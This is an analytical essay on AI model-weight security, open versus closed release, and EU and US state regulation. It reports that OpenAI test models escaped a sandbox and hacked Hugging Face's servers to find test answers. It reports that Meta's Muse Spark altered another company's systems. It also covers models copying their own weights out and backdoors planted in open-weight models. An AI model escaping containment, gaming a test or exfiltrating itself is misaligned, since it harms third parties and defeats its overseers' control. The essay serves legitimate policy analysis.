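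Software flaws do well on these tests. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Fixes can be harder to find in other fields. Knowing how to make a virus does not help defenders much if nobody can develop a vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that HIV still had none when they wrote. They also cite a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except giving up master keys, which are useful to landlords and hotels.

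"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. For example, a person who receives a convincing fraudulent message can't install a patch against it. Openness may help defenders more when a model finds flaws in software, because a company can run the same model on its own code and repair what it finds, although attackers will get to some systems first. A model with several dangerous abilities may therefore help defenders in one field and attackers in another.

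Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about much weaker models and deliberately considered only security. They accept that a disclosure which helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth making for economic growth or scientific progress. But they reject the popular excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A closed developer could ask itself the same question before skimping on security because a rival's open model is only months behind, though the value of that security would still depend partly on marginal risk.

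### The industry letter and failures behind closed doors

By the summer of 2026, policymakers in Washington had joined the argument. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration used export controls in June to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards on hacking tasks. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted talk of restricting open-weight models as well.

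The industry replied with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI, which was among the later ones to sign. Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. The list also includes Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, whose interest in openness is not mainly commercial.

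The signatories warn that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that a few closed providers would become single points of failure and leave critical technology in few hands. They argue that open weights let a broad community examine how models behave and find their vulnerabilities. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

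An attack on Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public site for sharing models, illustrates the first claim. OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased prototype, in an environment without normal internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had done it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's announcement. The developer of a closed model had apparently failed to notice what the model was doing before the victim found the damage.

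Published weights would not have prevented this. One of the models was still in internal testing, when an open-weight developer would also have kept it private. Outsiders needed a timely report, access to the logs and independent investigators, all of which a company can provide while keeping its weights secret. The incident is therefore a much stronger argument for disclosing what models do than for publishing their weights.

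The word "breached" also fits poorly in an argument against security duties, because a duty to guard weights is meant to prevent breaches. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to widen researchers' access to computing power, but they did not ask to be free of security duties. When they wrote of a long tradition of building on existing technologies, they were defending distillation in particular. Even there, they accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns, and they wanted targeted laws to address them.

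A more direct objection is that security duties could themselves concentrate power. Strong security has large fixed costs, such as specialised staff and separate hardware, which a giant company can bear more easily than a small one. A strict rule could drive smaller closed developers out of business or into partnership with a giant, leaving fewer firms in control of the technology. Lawmakers could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by demanding strong protection only for the most dangerous models, whose developers already spend heavily on training. A small company with one very capable model would still be affected most.

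In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to tolerate some concentration. He thought more openness would do mostly good in the short term, but warned that in the longer term, openness about source code and scientific methods could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause to test its system and add safety measures that slow it down. If its rivals are close behind, it may lose the race by pausing, and the winner may be a developer that skipped these precautions.

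This argument depends on the leader using its lead to be careful, and it has no force for people who distrust the leader more than they fear the race. Bostrom also thought that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, so he was not recommending secrecy in general. His distinctions fit the problem better than the letter's choice between open and closed models, because a company can publish its safety methods while keeping its weights private.

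### Defenders who need a model they control

The same attack produced the best evidence that defenders need open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's staff tried to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial services. The log contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

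The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Because they ran the model on their own servers, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials it referred to never left the company.

People drew different lessons from this. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, told Forlini that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission", and that publishing them was the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers already had. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, blamed the American safeguards, which he said made the country less competitive. In its more restrained written account, Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack,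 and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Closed developers could meet part of the need by verifying the identity of security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. That would help large organisations with time to apply, but a small firm under attack might not have an approved account, and any firm would still have to send sensitive data to an outsider. A model on the defender's own servers avoids both problems, although not every small firm could afford the hardware. The case shows a benefit that a complete ban on capable open-weight models would remove, but it doesn't show that releasing GLM 5.2 made the world safer on balance, because attackers can download it too.

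Hugging Face benefited from a model that Z.ai had chosen to publish, but it would not have benefited if someone had stolen Fable from Anthropic. A thief has no reason to share the stolen copy with hospitals or security teams, and a company cannot build its defences around a model it has no right to use. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a secret theft helps an attacker while giving defenders almost nothing, so in this respect it is worse than publication.

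The intruder also stole credentials and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign that the attack had altered the public models it hosts. Tampering is the main worry for an open-weight model, since everyone can already copy it, whereas a closed developer would also have had to worry that the intruder had copied its weights.

### A freedom to publish and its limits

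These arguments support a strong presumption that researchers may publish. They also support a limit on compelled secrecy. A government that wants AI research kept secret should have to say what it wants withheld and why, as American agencies must when they classify research. This limit matters most for insights, because protecting them can easily turn into a ban on talking about them. It is also a reason to define any duty to guard weights narrowly.

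The case for openness does not justify poor security for unpublished weights, because a duty to protect only the weight files would still let a company's staff publish their research.

A defender of openness might argue that a public leak would serve science, even if a secret theft would not, because researchers could study the leaked weights. But a developer that publishes deliberately can test the model first, warn the people it might endanger and release it in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers prepare defensive tools and publish them alongside their results, to favour defenders. A leak allows none of this, and whoever causes it decides for everyone else without the agreement of the developer or the public.

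The case for freedom to publish is also weakest where a theft would do the most harm. A developer can publish a harmless model, and poor security for it would put the public at little risk. But if a model could help someone cause a disaster, the example of 1940 suggests that even scientists devoted to openness should withhold it, and they would then have strong reason to guard it well.

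## The case that duties should follow capability and not the release decision

People blame a company that loses a model's weights through carelessness, but some of them may thank a company that publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Outsiders get the weights in both cases, so those who think duties should follow capability find the difference hard to justify. They would judge both companies by what the model can do and how carefully each company acted before outsiders got it.

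Meta's model weights have become public both through a leak and by Meta's own choice. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Mark Zuckerberg in a letter (US Senate, 2023). About a week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that Meta planned to offer the next version much more widely. Meta published the later Llama models itself.

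The senators asked how Meta had tried to prevent a leak, but they objected mainly that it seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment and had built few safeguards into the model. For example, LLaMA would write a message posing as a relative who needed money, while ChatGPT refused. These complaints would have been just as strong if Meta had published LLaMA deliberately. The senators also accepted that open models help research and competition, so they were not asking Meta to keep everything secret.

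### Two equally capable models

Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, train equally capable models. Either model could help a moderately skilled criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Ash keeps its weights private but monitors its staff poorly, and a contractor copies the weights and sells them to a gang. Birch tests its model for three months and then publishes the weights.

If harm were all that mattered, Birch would have done worse than Ash. Birch gives its weights to everyone, including the gang. If Ash's poor security gave the gang a one-in-ten chance of getting a model, Birch's decision made it certain, and helped every other gang as well. Ash can also point out that its carelessness could harm the hospital only through two crimes, the theft and the attack, while Birch's release could do so through the attack alone.

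Birch did test its model first, which is a good reason to blame it less. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI took similar care with gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. All three companies published their weights, so openness does not explain the difference in care.

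Testing has limits because, as Ramakrishnan points out, people often discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release. So Birch could test carefully and still misjudge its model's abilities. Ash may have run the same tests before it sold access. If so, it knew what a thief would gain, and its poor security is harder to excuse.

Birch's release may also help the hospital's defenders, as GLM 5.2 helped those at Hugging Face, while the theft from Ash will not. Researchers can study how Birch's model works internally, which Ramakrishnan says they generally cannot do through a company's servers. He favours negligence law partly because it lets courts consider such benefits to others. But the benefits vary by field. In his statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials,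 while building a defence would take years. A benefit to defenders can justify publishing a particular model, but Birch still has to find out whether its model provides one.

A developer's consent to release its weights matters less than it first appears. The contractor stole Ash's weights, while people download Birch's with its permission, but the hospital's patients agreed to neither the theft nor the release. Özcan and her co-authors warn that without substantial progress on safety, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". A company cannot accept that risk on the public's behalf, though a government could accept some of it by setting rules for release.

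Neither company can reliably get its weights back. The police might catch the gang before it passes on its copy, but Ash could never be sure they had found every copy. Birch knows what is in circulation and can warn hospitals, while Ash may not know it has been robbed. But Birch could have kept the model private while it learned more, and it deliberately gave up that option by publishing. Because publication is irreversible, it calls for more care beforehand.

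Birch's testing, its warnings and its help to defenders are therefore good reasons to judge it less harshly than Ash, but its willingness to give away its own property is not. A third company that published an equally capable model without testing it would be at least as careless as Ash.

The two companies' duties differ most for models that could do some harm but are safe enough to publish. Publishing such a model may help defenders more than it helps attackers. Birch can then publish it, but Ash still has a duty to guard an equivalent model, because a gang that secretly stole it could do harm while defenders got no benefit. Ash's duty weakens once Birch has published, since the gang can download Birch's model instead.

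### Testing every capable model

Amodei published his statement on 27 July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models. He also thought the reported ban would fail to stop cyberattacks and biological attacks, because the people who carry them out are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

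Amodei asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. An alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The tests would apply to open and closed models from any country, but would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Amodei thinks open weights may well be riskier, but he wants to settle the question by testing. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which means China's government would have to take part.

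Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, but not for a duty to guard weights. His proposal needs such a duty because a developer whose model fails the test would have to keep the weights private, and the model would then be a valuable target for theft. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that restricting release does very little against an attacker who can steal a model or afford to train one.

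That summer, American officials instead set up a voluntary safety review for AI models, which apparently excluded open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an essay in Tech Policy Press. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that developers should have to reduce the risks of their models to acceptable levels whether or not they make the "separate business decision" to publish the weights.

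MacCarthy's best example is almost a real-life version of Ash and Birch, with a single company in both roles. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the test environment, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and he says it makes no sense to let the company test that version less rigorously for that reason.

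Critics reply that testing the safeguards of an open-weight model is pointless, because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them (training a finished model further). This answer is weak, because only the owner of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. A better answer is to test what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to misbehave. If the model is still fairly harmless without them, their removal matters much less.

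Enforcement is harder. If a model fails its test after publication, a government can order American download sites and cloud companies to drop it, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them. MacCarthy compares such a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which some people break but which still reduce harm. The images are the closer comparison, since they are also files that anyone can copy. But a law that stops most people from using a file gives little protection if one person with a copy could start an epidemic, so the most dangerous models have to be tested before publication. American law cannot easily reach foreign developers, and MacCarthy, like Amodei, relies on cooperation with China. He would give foreign developers a reason to accept US safety rules by making compliance a condition of selling in the American market.

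Choi makes a similar case about liability in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, where he argues that liability for open-source AI "should not depend on openness". He thinks the opposite assumption draws on a discredited theory that charities should be immune from lawsuits. In his view, people who give code away can still be liable for harm. This fits Ramakrishnan's account of negligence, which covers careless releases as well as poor security. According to Mishcon de Reya, there is no precedent yet for suing a company over an attack that its open-weight model made possible.

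### Release in tiers

A test that only decides whether to publish or withhold a model would be crude. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several tiers, in which a developer may share a model more widely the better it can show that doing so is safe. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as approved scientists get access to medical data in the UK Biobank. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to offer for download, even to researchers with checked credentials.

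The same report gives an example of what happens without common standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure whether a model can help someone make such weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. The public could not find out, because DeepSeek did not have to run comparable tests and Anthropic had not disclosed its tests and thresholds.

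Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers and it still leaked, which shows the weakness of the middle tier. Checking credentials helps only if the recipients also protect their copies, so a tiered scheme would give every approved university and laboratory a duty to guard the weights. Özcan and colleagues recognise this, and want recipients to meet security standards like those for medical data. Neither kind of leak can be undone, but leaked weights also give strangers a working tool.

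Encryption might help protect weights that developers share. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the security company OPAQUE describes a system that keeps shared weights encrypted until the recipient's computer proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The developer can later withdraw access. But the system cannot distinguish an authorised key from one an attacker has physically extracted from the hardware, and such attacks have happened. Sandboxes are safer because the weights never leave the developer's control, but for the same reason they give researchers less freedom.

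### What open-weight developers still owe

On this view, open-weight developers would have three main duties: to guard the weights until they publish them, to decide carefully whether to publish, and to help users check that their copies are genuine.

An open-weight developer has secret weights to protect until it publishes them, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. If someone steals them before testing is finished, the thief has in effect made the release decision for the developer. An intruder could also alter the weights during this period, and the developer might then unknowingly publish the altered version.

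Deciding carefully involves testing the model with its safeguards removed, comparing it with what people can already use, and publishing the results so that outsiders can check them. This comparison has a weakness, which Özcan and colleagues call a "moving target". Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, so without a fixed threshold, ten such releases may expose the public to a risk that nobody would have accepted in one step.

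The duty to help users check their copies comes from guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the two companies want users to confirm where a model came from before they test how it behaves. Developers make this possible by computing a fingerprint of the weight file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signing it with a secret key. Users can then compute the fingerprint of their own copy and check it against the signature with the matching public key. Under the guidance, companies should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

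Testing cannot replace the signature, because an altered model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The security firm ProjectDiscovery hid such a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's login credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights.

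A signature proves that a file is the one the developer signed. It does not prove that the developer trained the model honestly, or stop criminals from removing the safeguards from their own copies. An open-weight developer who signs files must also protect the signing key after publication, because anyone who steals it can pass off an altered model as genuine. Unlike a duty to test for catastrophic risks, signing is worthwhile even for weak models, since a backdoor in a harmless chatbot can still steal passwords. The duty to sign follows more from publishing files that others rely on than from what the model can do.

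Some tools for meeting these duties already exist. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, NVIDIA launched a free set of tests and training methods on 1 December 2026 to help developers find and reduce risks in their models. An independent benchmarking company has also built NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks into an index that compares open and closed models on the same scale.

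### Responsibility and control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues that people should answer for the choices they control (*Responsibility follows control*, dri.es, July 2026). The developer of an open-weight model controls its training, testing and release. The site that hosts the files controls what checks it runs on them. A company that builds a product with the model decides what data and tools the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with driving, where carmakers certify that their cars are safe, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its licence for serving people it should have turned away.

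His principle fits well with duties based on capability. More capable models require more care, and those who control a model owe that care. A closed developer controls nearly everything, including access to the weights, so it owes nearly all the care for as long as it keeps the model. An open-weight developer owes most of its care before publication, while it still has control.

Buytaert does not let a developer use the principle to escape responsibility by giving control away, because the developer controls the decision to publish. But he would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or something comparably serious, much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to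 do so in time.

Birch's model may well not meet this high bar, since an attack on one hospital is terrible but probably not catastrophic in Buytaert's sense. His requirement that blocking must reduce the danger could also let each developer use the others as an excuse, which Shevlane and Dafoe warned against. He is more convincing about ordinary harms, which product builders and users can often prevent after a model is public. They can do much less about someone who runs a downloaded model at home to design a weapon.

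### The charge of regulatory capture

Companies sometimes shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Critics accuse closed-weight developers of this when those developers call for safety rules on open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed developers would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, and reports that David Sacks is among those who fear capture. After the senators wrote to Meta in 2023, policy analyst Adam Thierer made a similar charge, saying that some sellers of closed software would rather see open-source competition disappear, according to R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

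Amodei replies that less capable models would be exempt, so startups and universities would face no new costs. He also says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal, and he opposed the ban that would have done so most directly. Anthropic has also supported strict rules for itself. Axios reports that it backed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because a rich company may support expensive rules that its rivals would find even harder to afford.

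The exemption addresses the charge only for small developers. Anthropic's most serious open-weight competitors are companies such as Moonshot and Meta, whose best models would exceed any sensible threshold. The same test would affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model fails, its owner can add filters on its servers, test it again and start selling access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on such filters, so it may have to keep the weights private and lose the advantage that attracted its users. A defender of the rule can say that this reflects a real difference in danger, but closed developers would still gain customers from a rule they had asked for.

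A rule based on capability would look less self-serving if it also made closed developers pay for strong protection of their weights. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would bear most of that cost, while a company that published its model would pay only until release. Supporters of open models might accept a testing requirement. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* reports that when Nvidia launched an alliance for open-model security in July 2026, it called for "rigorous evaluation" and "clear rules against malicious misuse" alongside openness, but Nvidia did not say that the evaluation should be compulsory.

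The threshold would need to be low enough to cover models that could do serious harm but high enough to exempt university models, since covering those would confirm the critics' suspicions. Mishcon de Reya approves of exempting small developers but thinks AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. A public body could set them with advice from security experts and from both open and closed developers, and would have to revise them as models improved and defenders adapted.

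## What laws and company policies now require

Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have set thresholds above which developers must take extra care to protect the public. The thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, which a company can calculate in advance, rather than on a model's dangerous abilities, which it can discover only by testing. They apply to both open and closed developers. None of these laws requires a specific level of protection on a scale such as RAND's, so developers largely decide for themselves which thieves to guard against.

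### The European duty and its two exceptions

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page, requires these providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

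The article does not define "adequate" or name any attackers. The recitals in the Act's preamble, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own, are a little more specific. Recital 115, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* page, includes accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers to consider. Its suggested remedies include securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". By including algorithms, European law comes close to calling for the protection of insights, but only as one possible way of protecting a model.

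Publishing a model's weights does not formally remove the developer's cybersecurity duty. A table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists an exemption for free open-source models from two documentation duties, but none from the cybersecurity duty. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that the duty applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside another product. Read literally, the rule would require a developer to protect weights it had already published.

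In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice drafted by independent experts. Providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the code or in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, which left it to meet the Act's requirements by its own methods. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls.

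The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, commits signatories to protecting their models well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. This duty ends when the weights become "publicly available for download" or the company securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

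The exemption for weaker models codifies the idea of marginal risk. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, signatories could stop applying the code's security measures to any model less capable than K3. The best closed models were still ahead of every open one in October, so the exemption did not cover them. It probably covered much of what their developers had been selling a year earlier.

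However, the commitment gives no method for comparing two models. A closed model might do worse than K3 on most tests and still be better at designing a virus. Signatories have agreed to interpret the code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. A sensible company would therefore compare the dangerous abilities one by one, though one that wanted to save money might compare overall scores.

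The wording also doesn't specify who has to make the weights available. Read literally, it would end a developer's duty to guard a model after a leak like LLaMA's in 2023, even if the developer had published nothing. That would matter little for the leaked model, since copies would already be widespread, but the leak would also exempt every weaker model held by other signatories, including models that nobody had stolen. Because Article 55 contains neither exception, a company that relied on the code could not be sure the Commission would accept its reading.

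### What European signatories must guard against

Each signatory sets its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it plans to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects. The code does not list foreign intelligence agencies separately or require the company to defeat them, though a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect them. The company must explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, how its protections meet the goal and how far they match outside guidance. The code gives RAND's study as an example of such guidance.

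An appendix sets out the practical steps for a signatory company, which may replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective. The company keeps a register of every device and place where it stores unreleased weights, and encrypts the weights there and in transit. It decrypts them only into temporary memory, and its systems raise an alert if someone copies them to a device it does not manage. At least every six months, it reviews which people and programs have access. It also checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have access or might reasonably obtain it, and periodically tests its staff's integrity.

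The appendix lists the models themselves among the insider threats, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company's systems. Signatories must run their models in sandboxes to reduce this risk. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a sandbox may not contain a capable model, although no one reported that OpenAI's models copied out their own weights.

If a model's weights leave the company in a serious breach, the signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was injured. Laboratories that hold anthrax are under a similar rule and must report a loss whether or not anyone falls ill.

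The same chapter's detailed protections cover weights, while companies must share some of their insights with the regulator. A signatory's report on each model must cover changes that could affect risk across the field, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient. The AI Office must keep this information confidential. It may come to hold secrets from several competing companies, and under the custody argument it would owe the public some care in guarding them.

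Before publishing a model, an open-weight developer that signs the code must also assess the model's risks, and it may not put the model on the market unless it judges them acceptable. When it chooses safeguards, it must consider how it will distribute the model. One safeguard the code suggests is keeping the weights off download sites at first. The experts who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

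### Three American states and one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws that share its regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws' main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the European one.

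Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". This covers insiders as well as hackers, but the law does not specify how skilled a thief the company must be able to stop.

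California lets a frontier AI developer choose its own safety practices, but can punish it for not following them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, although the law is still unclear about what counts as a violation. A company that commits to less has fewer commitments it can violate. It may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

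The word "unreleased" in SB 53 may also be ambiguous. It most naturally describes weights that the company has not published, so the law protects a closed model's weights even when millions of customers already use the model. But SB 53 also requires companies to state a model's "release date", where "release" seems to mean launch. A company with poor security could argue that weights stop being unreleased when it starts selling access to the model. A court would probably reject this argument because the law uses a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and because the model would lose protection just as it became worth stealing.

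An open-weight developer of the same size has the same duty until it publishes its model. Publishing also counts as deployment, since it lets other people use, modify and copy the model, so the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at the same time. The law makes no exception when a similar model can already be downloaded. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it from "a source other than a foundation model". If two companies have models that can explain how to make a nerve agent, the fact that one model is downloadable does not excuse the other company, though it might in Europe.

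The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some serious crimes. It covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human supervision. If a gang used a stolen model to shut down a hospital but directed the attack itself, it would probably fall outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients died.

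The reporting rules have a larger gap. Companies must tell the state about stolen weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if the incident "results in death or bodily injury" or qualifies in some other way. A company that discovers someone has copied its best model therefore usually doesn't have to report it until the copy injures or kills someone. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the company may struggle to prove that its model caused the harm.

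An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it required developers to report stolen or accidentally released weights when there was demonstrable evidence that the incident had increased the risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that this version also required "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections. That resembles the standard of negligence law, under which a company can be liable even if it promised little. The earlier version also covered some models distilled from larger ones at a cost of at least $5 million, and it excluded certain academic research.

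The governor wanted the Act to match California's more closely, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of its text. The new version, in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026), has nearly the same clause on unreleased weights as SB 53 and, like SB 53, requires companies to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. But it requires more detail about how companies handle their security, and it puts the state's Department of Financial Services in charge, with the power to write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that this department has led in regulating cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it has the experience to make a vague duty specific.

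The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees the unredacted framework, reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, no American law had previously required such yearly audits. An auditor could check whether a company monitors its contractors as it says it does, but could not fail the company for promising too little.

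| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check on the framework | No compulsory audit | Financial regulator can make further rules | Independent audit every year |

In early December 2026, only California's duty to publish and follow a framework is in force. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against copying California's law nationally. It praised the earlier New York text for requiring reasonable cybersecurity and forbidding the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group wanted a federal law to let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. That would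 close the main loophole in the state laws, which let a company choose its own level of protection.

### A withdrawn export rule and a voluntary accord

The US government came closest to regulating weights directly in January 2025, during President Biden's last days in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to its control list. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where "dual-use" means having both civil and military uses.

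A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any foreign country, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The control also covered some weights that companies produced abroad with American technology. But it did not apply to published weights, so a company could have posted the same weights publicly online without a licence.

The rule exempted models with published weights, much as American export controls have long exempted published research. The exemption still gave companies an awkward incentive, because a developer that didn't want to apply for licences could avoid them by publishing its model's weights.

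The rule also addressed only part of the problem of theft, because its licensing requirements governed where owners could send their weights and would not stop someone from stealing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that the rule set security requirements for storing advanced chips, which might have protected weights indirectly by making the data centres that ran them more secure.

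Companies were due to begin complying on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it. The government still used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026.

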